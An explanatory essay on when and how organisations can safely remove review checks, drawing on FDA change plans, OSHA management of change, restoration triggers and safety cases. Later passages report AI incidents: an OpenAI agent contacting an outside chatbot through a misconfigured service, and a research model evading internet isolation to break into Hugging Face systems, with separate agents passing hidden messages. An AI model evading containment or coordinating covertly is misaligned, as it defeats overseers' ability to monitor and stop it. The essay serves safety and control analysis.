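A company might make a program that looks for strokes on brain scans and expect to retrain it with images from new scanners. Its plan might commit it to testing each new version on 2,000 scans that the program has never seen, and to releasing that version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes. The FDA reviews this plan once, and versions that pass the test can then go to hospitals without another application. If the company wants the program to look for tumours as well, it needs to go back to the FDA. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, also stress that some changes still need a new submission.

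This method moves the review earlier instead of removing it. The FDA examines the test before anyone knows the result, so the company cannot switch to an easier test after a disappointing result. But the company runs the test itself, and if the 2,000 scans come from one hospital, every new version could pass and still perform badly at other hospitals.

Small changes can also add up. If the plan allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could take the program from 95% to 85%. Alaska Airlines' rule on 10% extensions had the same weakness. A plan should compare every new version with the one the regulator approved. The company also needs new test scans from time to time, since a program repeatedly adjusted to pass one test may do well only on that test.

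Each change still needs its own test. CrowdStrike relied partly on an earlier test of the same type of rule when it released the rule that crashed millions of computers.

### Review the removal itself

An organisation can review the removal of a check as it would any other change. The workplace regulator OSHA has required American chemical plants to review changes formally since the 1990s, under its rule *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). Among other sites, the rule covers those that hold at least a set amount of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine.

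The rule's section on management of change applies to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before changing any of these, a plant must address five points, according to the current text in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations:

1. The technical basis for the change.
2. Its effect on safety and health.
3. What it means for operating procedures.
4. How long it needs to last.
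5. Who has to authorise it.

Before restarting the process, the plant must also inform and train the workers whose jobs the change affects. Only a "replacement in kind" is exempt from the review, such as when a mechanic swaps a worn valve for an identical one.

A plant that removes an inspection from its process procedures is changing a procedure, so it should go through these points. Removing the inspectors may also count as a change. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a 2009 OSHA memorandum on organisational changes. Mergers, staff changes and budget revisions can require a review if they may affect plant safety.

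These questions could have exposed the risk in Alaska Airlines' longer greasing interval. Anyone answering the second would have had to work out how much a dry nut could wear before the next end-play check, which the airline was also delaying. Asking the fifth could have brought in the aircraft's designers.

The method works only if somebody notices the change. Slow changes are easy to miss. For example, a reviewer's workload may double over a year while the procedure stays the same.

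The review can also become a formality, because a plant has to address the five points but can do so with weak answers. OSHA requires an audit at least every three years, and its guidance recommends that auditors interview staff and watch them work as well as read the documents.

The same guidance warns that temporary changes have caused several catastrophes. A well-known example is the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people. The chemical works had removed a cracked reactor and fitted a temporary pipe across the gap without a proper engineering design, and the pipe gave way about two months later. The guidance recommends that every temporary change have a procedure for returning the equipment to its original condition and a time limit, because without a limit the change may become permanent unnoticed.

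### Decide in advance when the step comes back

It is easier to agree on the conditions for restoring a check before removing it, because an organisation that has just saved money by dropping one will be reluctant to admit a mistake. The MASAI researchers set in advance the cancer detection rate at which they could stop the trial. Claude Code automatically returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row.

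The conditions should be specific enough that nobody can dispute whether they have been met, and somebody has to work out how often they would raise a false alarm. The software company with 1,000 changes a month could bring back full review whenever its audit of 48 changes finds one fault, or wait until an audit finds two. The table shows how likely each rule is to trigger full review in a given month.

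| Rule | If the sorting works (4 faults among the 950) | If it is no better than chance (19 faults) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore after one fault | 19% | 63% |
| Restore after two faults | 1% | 25% |

The first rule would needlessly bring back full review about twice a year, and managers would probably start to ignore it. The second would seldom raise a false alarm, but it would take four months on average to respond if the sorting were useless. The company could audit more changes, or let one fault trigger a larger audit and restore full review only if that audit finds more faults.

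Monitoring limits harm only if somebody acts on what it detects. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

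OpenAI now has a central system, the Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop command in a program. If the Control Room itself fails, the output of frontier models also stops. Other organisations can apply the same safe default by setting an expiry date for each exemption from review, so that full review resumes unless somebody can justify renewing the exemption.

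The conditions must also name the person who has to act. In Florida, four organisations besides FIGG knew about the cracks and none closed the road. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This makes it clear who decides, but the leaders who can reject a safeguard also have a commercial interest in releasing the model.

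Restoring a step requires people who can still perform it. A hospital that has let its second readers go cannot rehire them within a week. Until the new arrangement has been shown to work, an organisation should keep enough trained staff to run the old one, and count their wages as part of the cost of the new one.

### Put the evidence together in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim and breaks it down into smaller ones that somebody can test. The software company's main claim might be that customers will come to no more harm if it stops reviewing low-risk changes. This depends on at least three other claims: that the sorting puts most faulty changes in the top tier, that later safeguards stop most of the rest, and that the company will quickly restore full review if either of the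 first two is false. The audit provides evidence about the first claim, seeded faults about the second, and a practice drill about the third.

Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to find. A safety case for the Florida bridge would have needed a claim about the strength of the joints, and a reader could have seen that no calculation supported it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defined safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and offered early guidelines. It argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases to OpenAI's process for handling its most advanced models.

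In that process, a model starts in an isolated research environment, may then go to employees, and may finally go to the public. At the employee stage, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before each move, a safety review covers both the model and the safeguards around it. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, 日本時事新聞 reports. The safety argument has to change at each stage, because a claim that relies on isolation no longer holds once employees can use the model outside the isolated environment.

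OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. It calls them an "aspirational north star". That is a fair description of the difficulty, but it could also let a weak argument pass as a first attempt, so it matters a lot who judges the safety case. The internal advisory group and the board committee are both part of OpenAI. Outside testers examine its most capable models before public release, but employees have already been using them by then.

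Safety cases have failed in older industries too. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A public review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. People who write a safety case to support a decision they have already made will usually find some evidence for it. An organisation can reduce this risk by paying somebody else to look for flaws in the case.

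### Faults that these methods miss

Parallel running and random audits are nearly useless for very rare faults. If one item in a million is faulty, finding 300 faults means checking about 300 million items. Seeded faults can still be used to measure the catch rate, but the result will probably be too high, because a reviewer who sees a fault every half-hour is likely to do better than a reviewer who has seen nothing suspicious for years.

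If removing a check could lead to a disaster, restoring it afterwards is too late, and a quiet period is weak evidence that the removal was safe. If a plant drops a check and has no explosion for ten years, the rule of three still allows for an underlying rate of about one every three years. The organisation has to watch for smaller signs, such as the wear measured by the end-play check. OSHA's rule requires plants to investigate any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, and to start within 48 hours. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner.

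Risk tiers are weakest against people who hide faults on purpose. A dishonest clerk who knows that payments under £1,000 get no review will steal £900 at a time. Random audits are better, because the clerk cannot tell which payments will be audited. A 5% audit has a 64% chance of selecting at least one of 20 fraudulent payments, but the auditor still has to recognise that the invoice is false. Conditions for restoring a removed check take effect only after somebody detects the fraud.

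A computer system can also get around a safeguard. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model evaded the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be separate had left messages for each other in an internal store of software components. A random sample of ordinary work would probably never have exposed that weakness. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation, much as airports send people through security with real weapons. The rule of three does not apply to such attempts, however many fail, because the next attacker may be cleverer than those in the test.

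Management of change and safety cases rely on reasoning as well as counting past faults, so they can deal with faults that have never happened, but only if somebody thinks of them first. When a failure would be disastrous and no test can show that anything else would stop it, the organisation should keep the check or redesign the system so that the failure is no longer so dangerous. Nowlan and Heap's procedure requires such a redesign when no maintenance task works.
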